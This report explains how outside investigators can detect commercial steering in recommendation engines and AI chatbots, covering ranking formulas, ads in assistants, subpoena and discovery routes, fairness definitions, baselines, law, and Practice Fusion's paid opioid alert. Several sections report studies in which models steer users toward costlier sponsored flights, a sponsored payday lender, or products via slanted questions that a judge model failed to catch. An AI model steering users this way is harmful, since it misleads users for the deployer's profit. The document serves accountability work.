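# Detecting commercial steering in deployed recommendation models from outside the company

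## Recommendation models, commercial interests and what an investigator can compel

A recommendation model selects or ranks options for a user. Examples include an online shop's ranking algorithm and a chatbot that names a laptop, a hotel or a drug when someone asks for advice. Users often follow these recommendations. According to *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025), about 80% of viewing on Netflix follows the company's recommendations, and a 2013 McKinsey estimate traced 35% of Amazon's sales to its recommendation engine.

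The deployer, the company that runs the model and earns from what it recommends, often earns more from some options than from others. It may own one product, take a larger commission on another, or accept payment to promote a third. An option that earns the deployer more than its rivals is a favoured item. Commercial steering occurs when the deployer's financial interest changes what the model recommends and leaves the user worse off. A model can recommend a favoured item without steering, because the hotel that pays the highest commission may also be the best hotel for a particular traveller.

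*Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) quotes Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who called search engine bias "particularly insidious" because even experts find search engines hard to evaluate. In 1998, Brin and Page described how a search engine could add a small factor to the results of "friendly" companies and subtract one from the results of competitors. Users and outside investigators would see an ordinary page of results either way, and the adjustment would stay hidden unless someone with legal power could make the company hand over the formula.

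### Inside a ranking system

Suppose a shopper types "blender" into a shop's search box. The system pulls a few hundred candidates from a catalogue of millions, scores them, sorts them by score, and applies some final rules before showing the results. The score usually estimates how likely this shopper is to click or buy. According to Garcia Pires and colleagues, most systems base that estimate on both what similar users have liked (collaborative filtering) and how closely an item's recorded features, such as brand or genre, match what the user seems to want (content-based filtering).

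A commercial term is any part of the system through which the deployer's earnings affect the output. The easiest kind to picture is a weight in the score:

score = relevance + w × profit per sale

Suppose blender A has a relevance of 0.80 and earns the shop $2, while blender B has a relevance of 0.76 and earns $9. With w at zero, A ranks first. With w at 0.01 per dollar, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.85, so B ranks first, though both look like reasonable recommendations to the shopper.

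A company can get the same result without any such weight by training the scoring model to predict revenue instead of satisfaction. The "relevance" score then reflects profit, and there is no separate number for anyone to find. The company can also keep rival products out of the candidate pool before scoring, or reserve the top slot for its own brand afterwards. A 2020 study by Hunold and co-authors, cited by Garcia Pires and colleagues, found that online travel agents ranked hotels lower when those hotels charged less on competing sites, although a traveller looking for a cheap room would presumably want them ranked higher.

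Economists call it self-preferencing when a platform ranks its own products above better or equal rivals. This can happen without anyone writing an instruction to favour those products, which makes it hard to classify. A platform knows exactly which product details raise an item's ranking, so it can fill in those details completely for its own goods, while outside sellers guess. Content-based filtering then ranks the platform's products higher, they collect early clicks, and collaborative filtering uses those clicks to raise them further.

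### Inside a chatbot

A chatbot takes more steps to reach a recommendation. Its developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, then trains it further on example answers, people's ratings of answers, and automatic reward signals. The company that puts the model into a product is called the operator, and it may or may not be the developer. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally never sees. For a shopping question, the product often also runs a search and gives the model the results. The model then writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time.

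Commercial preferences can enter at each of these stages. Raters could give higher marks to answers that mention a partner's product, and the model would learn to favour it without anyone stating a rule. The operator could add a line to the system prompt instructing the model to prefer certain hotels. The search step could draw only on a list of paying merchants, so the model might compare the options fairly and still recommend a favoured item. At the writing stage, the operator could insert a product, or a link that pays commission, into text the model has already produced.

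Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, review proposals for auctions in which advertisers bid to shift the probabilities of the model's next word or to place an ad in a particular segment of the answer. As of May 2026, they knew of no publicly documented product that discloses an open auction for space inside the answer's text. They also point out that an answer can influence readers without naming a product. It can dwell on the advantages of a whole category or omit the option of buying nothing, leaving no sponsored product for the reader to notice.

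Outsiders can also steer a chatbot's recommendations. For example, a seller can rewrite a product description so that shopping agents pick the product more often, without the deployer's help and perhaps against its wishes. To the user, this looks the same as steering by the company. Qiu and Mei separate paid advertising, self-preferencing and third-party manipulation because they call for different remedies, respectively disclosure, antitrust enforcement and better security. An investigator who shows only that a chatbot favours brand X has therefore not established who is responsible.

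### Why steering pays, and what restrains it

Commissions are the clearest motive for steering. In the blender example, the shop earns an extra $7 for each buyer it moves from A to B. It has to weigh that gain against the risk that the buyer is disappointed and goes elsewhere. If a regular customer is worth $200 in future profit, steering is profitable as long as it raises the chance of losing that customer by less than 3.5 percentage points (7 divided by 200).

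The risk of losing users depends on whether they can tell that a recommendation was bad. They can usually tell within half an hour that they dislike a film, but someone who receives the second-best treatment or an overpriced insurance policy may never find out, because they never see how the alternative would have gone. So companies probably fear losing users least in the areas where steering can do the most harm.

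Subscription services have a less obvious motive to steer, since they earn the same monthly fee whatever the user watches. But if a streaming service pays a royalty each time someone plays a third party's film, and nothing when someone plays its own, it saves money by recommending its own. Drugov and Jeon explain that this motive tends to disappear because worse recommendations make the subscription worth less, so the platform and the film's owner can both gain by replacing the royalty with a lump sum. An extra play then costs the platform nothing. Netflix does license content for fixed fees.

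Drugov and Jeon then show that bias can survive even so. In their model a platform owns content A, licenses content B from another firm, and deals with the same users over two periods. Users do not know which content suits them. The platform does, and it recommends A to everyone whose taste lies on A's side of a cut-off. An honest platform puts the cut-off where a user would get equal value from either; a biased one shifts it by an amount b. With only one period, the most profitable choice is b = 0, because accurate matching supports the highest subscription price. With two periods, the platform sets its first-period bias after the first fee and price are already settled, so the bias costs nothing now and can only affect later profit, which is

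α × (value users expect with both A and B) + (1 − α) × (value users expect with A alone)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the platform's bargaining power against the owner of B. Every user who hears "A suits you" comes to expect more from A. That raises the second quantity, which is what the platform could fall back on if talks with B's owner broke down, and so it lowers the fee the platform must pay next time. The first quantity pulls towards whichever content people already think is better. A platform with strong bargaining power and weak content of its own may therefore over-recommend its rival's.

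The bias in this model can be large. If quality is equal, the platform recommends its own content to every user in the first period unless its bargaining power exceeds two-thirds. This isn't a forecast, because real platforms face several competitors and users who ignore advice, and the model includes neither. But it does mean that a deployer can't rule out a motive for steering just by showing that it pays flat fees. The licensing contracts and their renewal dates are worth requesting.

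A motive to steer recommendations does not establish that a company did so. Amazon has a strong incentive to promote its own brands, but Garcia Pires and colleagues gather conflicting evidence on whether it does. Waldfogel found that Amazon's own products ranked on average 24 places above similar ones from other sellers. Jürgensmeier and Skiera measured products' exposure across the whole site, not only in search results, and found little sign that Amazon systematically favoured its own.

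### Advertising in AI assistants in late 2026

ChatGPT has the most publicly documented advertising business. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads, and by 21 October it was selling them in 89 countries, with more than 100,000 advertisers to date and 1.2 billion people using the chatbot each week, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualised ad revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) that OpenAI's goals were $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Growth on that scale gives OpenAI an incentive to loosen any limits it promises on where ads may appear.

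OpenAI makes a firm promise of "answer independence" in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026): "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." TechInformed found a stronger version in the company's help pages, where OpenAI states that ads run on systems separate from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" responses.

OpenAI has since described how ChatGPT's ad system works, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The system turns the conversation into search queries to find possible ads, and a language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. Filters then check relevance, policy and budgets, an auction determines the winner and the price, and another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. The ad services, models and code are all separate from those that write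 the answer.

OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". OpenAI does not publish the formula, but in the textbook version the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to have won. An advertiser who bids $3 per click with relevance 0.8 (a product of 2.4) beats one who bids $5 with relevance 0.4 (a product of 2.0), and pays $2.50. When the test began in February, OpenAI gave users a simpler description in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), saying it would show the most relevant of several advertisers first. The design may have changed since then, but an investigator would still want the dated internal version of each description.

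The other large assistants vary a good deal. The table draws on Qiu and Mei's survey of official statements as of May 2026 and adds later changes to ChatGPT and Google's products. These include more ads in AI Mode, Google's conversational search (Sood 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*), and a Google DeepMind job advert (Dosi 2026, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*).

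| Assistant | Advertising or commerce | Company's public position |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below answers for adults on the Free and Go tiers | Ads are labelled, separate and without influence on answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ad block below the answer, with an "ad voice" that explains its connection to the chat | Ads sit apart from the organic response |
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Ads around AI Overviews and, in some markets, within them; sponsored listings in AI Mode, including after follow-up questions in the US | Clear labels distinguish ads |
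| Gemini app | No documented ads in May; the December job advert points to ads based on conversations | In January, no current plans for ads |
| Meta AI | Shopping mode; chats may inform ads on Meta's other services | No disclosure of paid placement in answers |
| Perplexity | Product cards and in-app purchase | Advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links, no advertiser influence on responses, no unsolicited product placement |

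Statements like Google's "no current plans" describe only a company's position at the time. Google made its statement two days before OpenAI's January announcement, as Fortune (2026) noted, and the position held for less than a year before the job advert appeared.

Even a promise that a company keeps exactly can leave some commercial interests uncovered. OpenAI's promise covers the influence of ads on answers, but it does not mention products that OpenAI owns or fees from purchases made through the chat. Ads and answers are also not fully separate. A user can press "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, and the chat model then reads the ad and comments on it, as MediaPost described in *Simo: How OpenAI Ads, Adult Mode Will Work*. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, which let a user who clicks an ad chat with an agent that the business sponsors.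 Google has opened Search and Gemini to more than 50 outside apps without saying what fees apply or how it ranks the apps, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google opens preview for third-party apps inside Search and Gemini*. That ranking could determine which app is used when two connected apps can both book the same taxi.

### Who can see what

Journalists and academics mostly have the same access as ordinary users, who can type questions and read answers. They can learn a lot this way. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts to study ChatGPT's ads and found that lower-income users were more likely to see them, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. But adding more accounts would not reveal a system prompt's revision history or the reason for a ranking weight.

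Full access means having the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), training data and code, and being free to run and alter the model. The developer has full access, but a deployer that rents the model does not. In that case, an investigator may have to subpoena the deployer for the system prompt and logs, and the developer for the training records.

Subpoena-level access lies between these. It lets an investigator compel documents, logs and a limited number of supervised queries, but not freely use the model's internals. In the United States, government agencies and parties to lawsuits can obtain it through different legal procedures.

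The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can issue a civil investigative demand under section 20 of the FTC Act before it files a case. The demand can require documents, physical items, written answers or reports, and oral testimony, and it must state the conduct under investigation. The recipient can petition the agency to narrow or quash the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Many state attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. Section 20 does not list live use of a model among the things the FTC can demand. An agency could plausibly ask a company to run a set of prompts and file the outputs as a written report, but the company's own staff would run the test.

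The FTC is already using its powers on AI developers. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Neither report describes an inquiry into recommendations, but the same legal basis would cover one, because a false public statement that matters to consumers is a standard example of a deceptive practice. "Ads do not influence the answers" would qualify if false, as would Anthropic's promise about Claude. The agency would have less basis for a case against a company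 that has made no such promise.

Private litigants rely on civil discovery. The federal rules entitle each side to material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case. Rule 34 lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronically stored information, which makes it the natural basis for a request to run supervised queries. In copyright suits against OpenAI, courts have already issued orders under the same rules for chat logs and supervised inspection of training data. The drawback is that a plaintiff generally has to file a complaint with plausible facts before discovery opens, and in a steering case the most telling facts are inside the company.

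Both routes reach third parties, which matters more now that OpenAI works with outside ad-technology firms. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI has brought in Magnite and PubMatic, whose software advertisers use to set budgets and place bids for ChatGPT ads. These firms presumably keep their own records, which an investigator can compare with OpenAI's.

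Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest online services to give data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks in the Union, which under the act include harm to consumer protection. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. They apply through a national regulator and cannot use the process to question employees or search email. The company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets.

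The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the act on 31 August 2026, the same day OpenAI opened self-service ad buying across Europe. The extra duties apply four months after the Commission notifies a company, so researchers should be able to start making requests around the end of December. A designated service that shows ads must also keep a public, searchable archive of them, showing who paid for them and how they were targeted. The Commission has broader powers than researchers, because it can inspect premises and order a company to open its databases and algorithms and explain them.

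## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

A civil investigative demand must state the conduct under investigation, and "the assistant is biased" is too vague to do that. The claim is also too vague to test, because it combines several accusations that can be true or false independently.

Consider a fictional travel assistant, a chatbot that recommends hotels for a company that earns a commission on each booking. A user wants a room for one night, and two hotels of equal quality have one free. Hotel A costs $100 and pays 10% commission, so the company earns $10. Hotel B costs $110 and pays 20%, so the company earns $22. Recommending B therefore costs the user $10 and earns the company $12 more. (The other $2 comes from the hotel: B keeps $88 of its higher price, while A would have kept $90.)

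An accusation of commercial steering against this company contains three claims, and often a fourth:

1. Departure: the assistant's recommendations are worse for users than the user-interest baseline, which is what they would have received if the deployer's earnings had played no part.
2. Direction: the departures tend towards favoured items, here the hotels that pay more.
3. Cause: the company's earnings cause the departures.
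4. Knowledge: people at the company knew about this or intended it.

Suppose the company's logs show that the assistant recommended B to 700 of 1,000 users who could have had either hotel. If the hotels are equal, that establishes departure. It is weak evidence of direction, because with only these two hotels any mistake favours B. An assistant that favours expensive hotels in general would produce the same 700. So the investigator also needs pairs in which the more expensive hotel pays the lower commission, to see which one the assistant picks.

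Even a consistent lean towards high-commission hotels could come from something else those hotels share, such as a famous name. To show that the commission causes the lean, the investigator has to find out what the assistant would recommend if only the commission changed.

Evidence of what a company knew comes mostly from emails, test results and testimony, and it can't replace evidence of cause. A company that trains its model to predict revenue could steer users without anyone deciding to, and a company that tries to steer users can fail. In Li's (2026) *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, a language model wrote a question for a simulated shopper, and a separate recommender used the answer to choose a product. Telling the language model that the platform would benefit from one product changed none of the 40 choices. But when Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in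 AI Chatbots?*, put a mild suggestion to favour sponsoring airlines in the system prompt of the model that made the recommendation, 18 of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. An investigator who finds such a prompt in a company's files still has to measure its effect.

### Self-preferencing as a fairness problem

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness ask whether a decision, such as a loan approval, depends on a sensitive attribute like race or sex. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same had the attribute been different. Haupt's *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* applies this idea to platforms, where the sensitive attribute is whether the platform owns the item or is otherwise affiliated with it.

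The simplest rule would forbid the ranking from using ownership at all, which fairness researchers call "unawareness". But if a shop delivers its own goods more reliably, a ranking that ignored ownership would serve buyers worse. The rule is also easy to get around, because a formula that leaves out ownership can still reward products that ship from the shop's own warehouse.

Haupt instead lets ownership affect the ranking through one channel only, a prediction of how users will respond. The technical name for such a permitted channel is a resolving variable. For each offer, let F be 1 if it is favoured and 0 if not, let R be its rank, let C describe the competing offers, and let P be the predicted chance that the user clicks or buys at each possible rank. The central condition is

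F ⊥ R | P, C

Among offers with the same prediction and the same competitors, an offer's rank is statistically independent of whether it is favoured.

A company could satisfy this condition dishonestly by inflating the predictions for its own products. Haupt therefore also requires calibration:

E[P at rank r | X, F, C] = E[Y | X, F, C, do(R = r)]

Here X stands for the offer's features, and Y is 1 if the user clicks or buys. The term do(R = r) means that someone deliberately places the offer at rank r. This matters because an offer at the top gets clicks partly because of its position, so past clicks alone would make the offers a platform favours look more appealing than they are.

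Haupt extends the definition to AI agents that earn affiliate fees, so it can apply to the travel assistant. Suppose 30% of users would book A if the assistant recommended it, and 24% would book B if it recommended B. The expected earnings per recommendation are 0.30 × $10 = $3.00 for A and 0.24 × $22 = $5.28 for B. An assistant that maximises earnings breaks the condition because it recommends B even though A has the higher predicted booking rate.

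Features such as return policy, seller rating and delivery method can act as proxies for ownership. Under Haupt's proposal, the platform measures how strongly each feature correlates with ownership and publishes a cut-off. Features whose correlation exceeds the cut-off can inform the prediction but cannot enter the ranking directly. Suppose the travel company gives an "instant confirmation" badge only to hotels on its 20% plan. If users value instant confirmation, they will book those hotels more often, and the prediction will reflect that. A separate ranking bonus for the badge would in effect reward commission.

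The definition also explains why simple comparisons mislead. In one of Haupt's examples, users click on a platform's own offers 12% of the time in a prominent slot, and on similar offers from other sellers 10% of the time. That gap could reflect favouritism or some appeal that the recorded features miss. Haupt proposes assigning the slot at random among offers with the same predicted merit and checking whether a gap remains.

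Haupt's definition covers direction and cause well, but it is weaker on harm to users, because the outcome it uses is normally a click or a purchase. Suppose the assistant describes B so warmly that 32% of users would book it. The prediction now favours B, so the assistant can recommend it without breaking the condition, but each user who books it still pays $10 for nothing. For AI agents, Haupt describes the prediction as one of the user's "utility or success". That would solve this problem, but a company can count clicks much more easily than it can measure utility. An investigator therefore needs a separate way to judge what was good for the user.

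### Choosing a baseline

Nobody can directly observe what a company with no financial interest would have recommended to a user, so the investigator picks a stand-in, such as "the cheaper of two equal hotels", and counts departures from it. Those departures can have innocent causes, so the claim that the company's financial interest caused them needs its own evidence. The investigator should fix the stand-in before seeing the results. Otherwise, the company can fairly object that the investigator chose the one that made the company look worst.

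Price at equal quality is the easiest stand-in to defend, and the one that fits the two hotels. Wu and colleagues used it for flights, giving each model a cheap flight and an expensive one that were otherwise equal. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that no airline's reputation could explain the results. Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the study in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) and found that its central claims held up. They also found that three unnoticed errors in their own set-up had each shifted a reported rate by tens of percentage points, so the direction of such results is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

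The models in Wu and colleagues' study recommended the more expensive flight 64% of the time to well-off users and 49% of the time to poorer ones. The flights were otherwise equal, so the well-off users got nothing for the extra money. Real hotels are rarely equal, so a company whose model recommended more expensive hotels to well-off users could reply that those users probably preferred a nicer room.

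Judging recommendations by the user's stated criteria avoids some of this argument. If someone asks for the cheapest room near the station, anyone can check whether they got it. But most people state only part of what they want, and the assistant can influence which part by choosing what to ask.

In one of Li's examples, a shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones. Pair B is much more comfortable, pair A is much better in another respect, and they have the same battery life. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about comfort answers "comfort", and so does one who cares most about the quality the assistant left out. The assistant recommends B to both. On Li's scale, B is worth 0.80 to the shopper who wanted comfort and 0.53 to the other shopper, for whom A is worth 0.76. The transcripts are identical, so a reader can't tell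 which shopper is worse off.

Li then told the question-writing model to ask slanted questions of this kind, and the share of cases that ended with the sponsored product rose from 40% to 70%. A second model, acting as a judge, rated all 20 sampled slanted conversations as consistent with the evidence shown, although five had left the simulated shopper clearly worse off. The judge faulted all 20 when it checked whether the question had covered the main trade-off. The study used simulated shoppers and an explicit instruction to slant the questions, so it does not establish that companies do this. But it does mean that a baseline built on stated criteria should cover the assistant's questions as well as its answers.

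A professional guideline can serve as the baseline for medical treatment or personal finance, though no comparable guideline exists for hotels. Neither the company nor the investigator wrote it, and it can recommend buying nothing. That matters for products such as payday loans, where even a fair comparison of two lenders would leave out the option of not borrowing. In Maier and colleagues' replication, two OpenAI models promoted a sponsored payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. But guidelines can lag behind the evidence, their writers may have industry ties, and many leave several acceptable options among which a company could still steer users.

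Companies already record later satisfaction and returns, but these measures can miss steering because users can only regret a choice if they know what they missed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book from a catalogue with a fifth of its books sponsored at random. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when a chatbot promoted it, against 22.4% with an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Afterwards they could swap the book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. Once they learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points. Perhaps most of them had lost little, since random sponsorship does not pick worse books, or perhaps they didn't know which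 book they would otherwise have found. Satisfaction data can't distinguish between these explanations. Returns are even less informative for hotels, because a guest can't return a night's stay.

Sales figures have the same weakness. As Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart*, bookings rise when an assistant finds better matches and also when it pushes worse ones. *TourMart* instead has the same simulated traveller consider the same trip twice, once with a message from an assistant that knows the commissions and once with a plain factual template as the baseline. In the main test, the assistant's message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points. The test used trips close to the traveller's threshold for accepting, so the effect would probably be smaller across all trips. The two messages also differ in persuasive prose as well as knowledge of commissions, so an assistant that wrote enthusiastically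 about every hotel might produce some of the same gap.

### Innocent explanations

Hotel B may be the better hotel. In Li's test, the sponsored product was the best choice for the shopper in 16 of the 40 cases. A high commission could even be a sign of quality, because a hotel that expects guests to come back can afford to pay more for their first visit. To separate quality from steering, an investigator can look for hotels whose commission changed while the rooms and prices stayed the same. If recommendations of B rose when its commission went from 10% to 20%, its quality can't explain the rise.

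A favoured item may also cost less to supply. *How to implement the self-preferencing ban*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives a hypothetical example in which Amazon ranks products by price and its own come first because its size makes them cheaper. Amazon might have chosen price because shoppers want low prices, or because it knew its own products would win. The ranking would look the same in either case. Bruegel proposes making platforms justify such criteria with independent tests of what changes when a criterion is removed. It also helps to check whether the saving reaches the user. If it lowers the price, the recommendation may be good for both sides, but if it only widens the company's margin, it gives the user no reason to prefer the item.

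Store brands provide the strongest case that self-preferencing can benefit customers. A shop that recommends its own paracetamol over a branded version that has the same active ingredient but costs twice as much is favouring itself and saving the customer money. The title of the International Center for Law & Economics' *Platform Self-Preferencing Can Be Good for Consumers and Even Competitors* states the general argument. An investigator can test whether it holds for a particular shop by looking at periods when the store brand cost more than an equivalent rival. A shop that is acting for its customers should stop recommending its own product during those periods.

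Famous brands pose a different problem, because models favour them without any payment. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) collected 19,200 answers from three AI search engines to shopping questions in Italy. The 20% of brands searched for most on Google appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The pattern was just as strong when the engines could not search the web, so the models had evidently learned it in training. If hotel B belongs to a famous chain, the assistant might recommend it for that reason alone.

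Fame could explain why an assistant prefers a known chain to an unknown guesthouse, but it is a weaker explanation for a choice between two known chains when the assistant has read equal descriptions of both. In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues had four models rank five product pages and changed only the names on one of them. That page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand than under an invented one, but when they tried two other real brands on it, the more famous one had no significant advantage. Large chains can also often negotiate lower commissions, in which case a bias towards fame would make the assistant recommend favoured items less often. An investigator can replace both hotels' names with invented ones, check whether the assistant still recommends B, and then swap the commissions.

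Some models also make mistakes that look like commercial steering. According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), models can produce extreme estimates of what a user would pay when the prompt hints that the user likes expensive options, and some favour whichever option comes first. An assistant with no information about commissions might therefore recommend the $110 hotel to a user who mentions an anniversary. Removing the hint or reversing the list would reveal such a mistake. But a company could still be using order bias to steer users, by sorting the hotels by commission before passing them to the model, so the investigator should ask who chose the order and why.

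### What the law requires

None of the main laws requires proof of all four claims.

Under US deception law, a practice is illegal if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide (FTC, 2016). The FTC does not have to prove actual injury, according to an outline of FTC law published by NYIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers in New York. It also does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It does have to show that its allegations are more likely true than not, which is the ordinary standard in civil cases.

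Which of the four claims matters most depends on what the company told users. Suppose the travel company's website promises that commissions never affect its recommendations. Proof of cause would show that this promise is false, even if users who booked B were no worse off. If the website instead promises the best price, proof of departure is enough, whatever the cause.

A company that made no promises may still be liable under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* if it omits information that users need in order not to be misled. The agency can sometimes presume that an omission creates a false belief, but in other cases it needs outside evidence, such as a survey of what users think determines the assistant's choices. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC's rules on deception cover rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments.

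The Anti-Kickback Statute applies only to health care that a federal programme such as Medicare may pay for, so it would not cover hotel bookings. It could cover an assistant that recommends drugs and takes money from their makers. The U.S. Code (2018) makes it a felony, with up to ten years in prison, to "knowingly and willfully" pay someone to recommend such a purchase, and taking the money is also a crime. This is true even if the drug is the best one available and the payment did not change the recommendation. The hard part is proving intent, though Whistleblower LLC, a law firm, says it is enough that one purpose of the payment was to induce referrals or purchases.

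A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Civil suits over kickbacks, which usually rely on the False Claims Act, require only that the allegations are more likely true than not. But some appeals courts also require plaintiffs to prove the causal claim that the government would not have received the bill without the kickback.

Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as such, from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from others. It also requires them to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms. Bruegel notes that gatekeepers can't defend a breach by showing that it benefits consumers. A separate 2019 EU regulation required platforms to state the main criteria behind their rankings, which gives an investigator a public description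 to compare with the real system.

The European Commission applied Article 6(5) to Google Search in July 2026 and fined the company €460 million. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (European Commission, 2026) covers services including hotel, flight and shopping comparison. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026), the Commission had to establish that Google displays a separate service of its own with its search results, that others offer similar services there, and that Google treats its own more favourably. It did not have to show harm. To justify the fine, it found that Google "could not have been unaware" of the breach. This is a finding of negligence, which is much easier to support than one of deliberate intent.

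The Commission's approach is stricter than Haupt's in one respect. A platform could base its rankings entirely on honest predictions of what users will click and still break the rule, if rivals can't get the same pictures, filters and boxes. According to PPC Land, the Commission also rejected arrangements that, without justification, require rivals to become Google's business partners to get equal prominence.

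| Claim | US deception law | Anti-Kickback Statute | EU Article 6(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the baseline | Needed if the company promised the best option | Not needed | Not needed |
| Direction towards favoured items | Not needed, but useful evidence | Not needed | Needed, for the gatekeeper's own products and services |
| Cause: the deployer's earnings | Needed if the company promised independence | Payment must aim to induce a purchase or recommendation; some courts require an effect in civil suits | Not needed |
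| Knowledge or intent | Not needed | Needed | Negligence is enough for a fine |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt for a crime; more likely than not in civil suits | Commission must support its finding with evidence; gatekeeper must demonstrate that its measures comply |

The travel company would probably escape Article 6(5) even if it were a gatekeeper, because it owns neither hotel. The article's main prohibition covers a platform's own products and services, not outside firms that pay it more. It is also unclear how the rule applies to AI answers. The July decision does not cover Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode, and the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes talks with Google about them as continuing.

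## Requesting and reading internal documents: lessons from drug marketing

Internal documents can help an investigator test all four claims. For example, a contract identifies the favoured items, and a dated settings file can show the day a commission began to affect a ranking.

Drug marketing is the best field for practicing how to read internal company documents. Lawsuits and prosecutions have made thousands of pages public, and in one case a drug company paid for a recommendation in the software doctors used to treat patients.

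### What to request

| Request | What to specify | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with sponsors | Statements of work, side agreements, renewal dates and the department whose budget paid | Identifies the favoured items and what the sponsor bought |
| Pricing and return-on-investment models | Every version of the spreadsheet, with its assumptions | Reveals which change in users' behaviour the company was selling |
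| Design drafts | The edit history, the editors' names and job titles, and emails about each change | Can link a change in the recommendations to a commercial motive |
| Launch reviews | Everything sent to legal, medical or safety reviewers, and their objections | Bears on what the company knew and what its reviewers never saw |
| Records of live experiments | Every version tested, the measure that decided the winner, and results for users as well as revenue | May contain the company's own estimate of the effect |
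| System prompts and ranking settings | All dated versions, and the complete text the model received for a sample of requests | Can expose a commercial term and the date it took effect |
| Reports to sponsors | Slides, dashboards and the sponsor's questions | Reveals what both sides counted as success |

For the fictional travel assistant, the contracts would confirm that hotel B pays a 20% commission, and the settings would show whether the ranking uses that commission. The experiment records might show that the company had already compared versions of the assistant with and without access to the commissions.

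A deployer may object that a request for everything at once is disproportionate. An investigator can start with the contracts and settings, which are short, and use the names in them to decide whose email to request next. The investigator should also send the sponsor a matching request, because the sponsor may have kept a message that the deployer deleted.

### How Practice Fusion sold an alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for patient records. It earned money partly by creating clinical decision support alerts for drug companies. These messages appear during an appointment and suggest that the doctor consider a test or treatment. In January 2020 the company admitted taking kickbacks for one such alert and agreed not to contradict the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) if the case went to court. The sponsor, identified there as "Pharma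 Co. X", was OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma, which pleaded guilty that November, according to the Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in autumn 2013. They discussed a tool to screen patients for risk of opioid abuse early on but didn't pursue it. By March 2015 Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses of its leading opioid. On 31 March Practice Fusion's staff went to Purdue's headquarters and proposed a pain alert "based on" the "brand objectives" of three extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours. The objectives included reaching patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but earned Purdue less.

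Practice Fusion then built a spreadsheet to estimate the "commercial impact". One version predicted 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue, or roughly $3,000 to $4,100 per patient. The company estimated Purdue's return at 5.8 to 7.8 times its cost. Dividing the revenue by the return gives a cost of about $1.45 million, about 50% more than Purdue eventually agreed to pay. The price may have come down, or the figures may come from different versions of the spreadsheet, which is a good reason to request every version.

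An email about an earlier version of the alert listed three expected sources of revenue: doctors keeping patients on a consistent dose for two years, switching others from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, and starting new patients on extended-release ones. Anyone who read the email would have known the alert's purpose months before it was designed.

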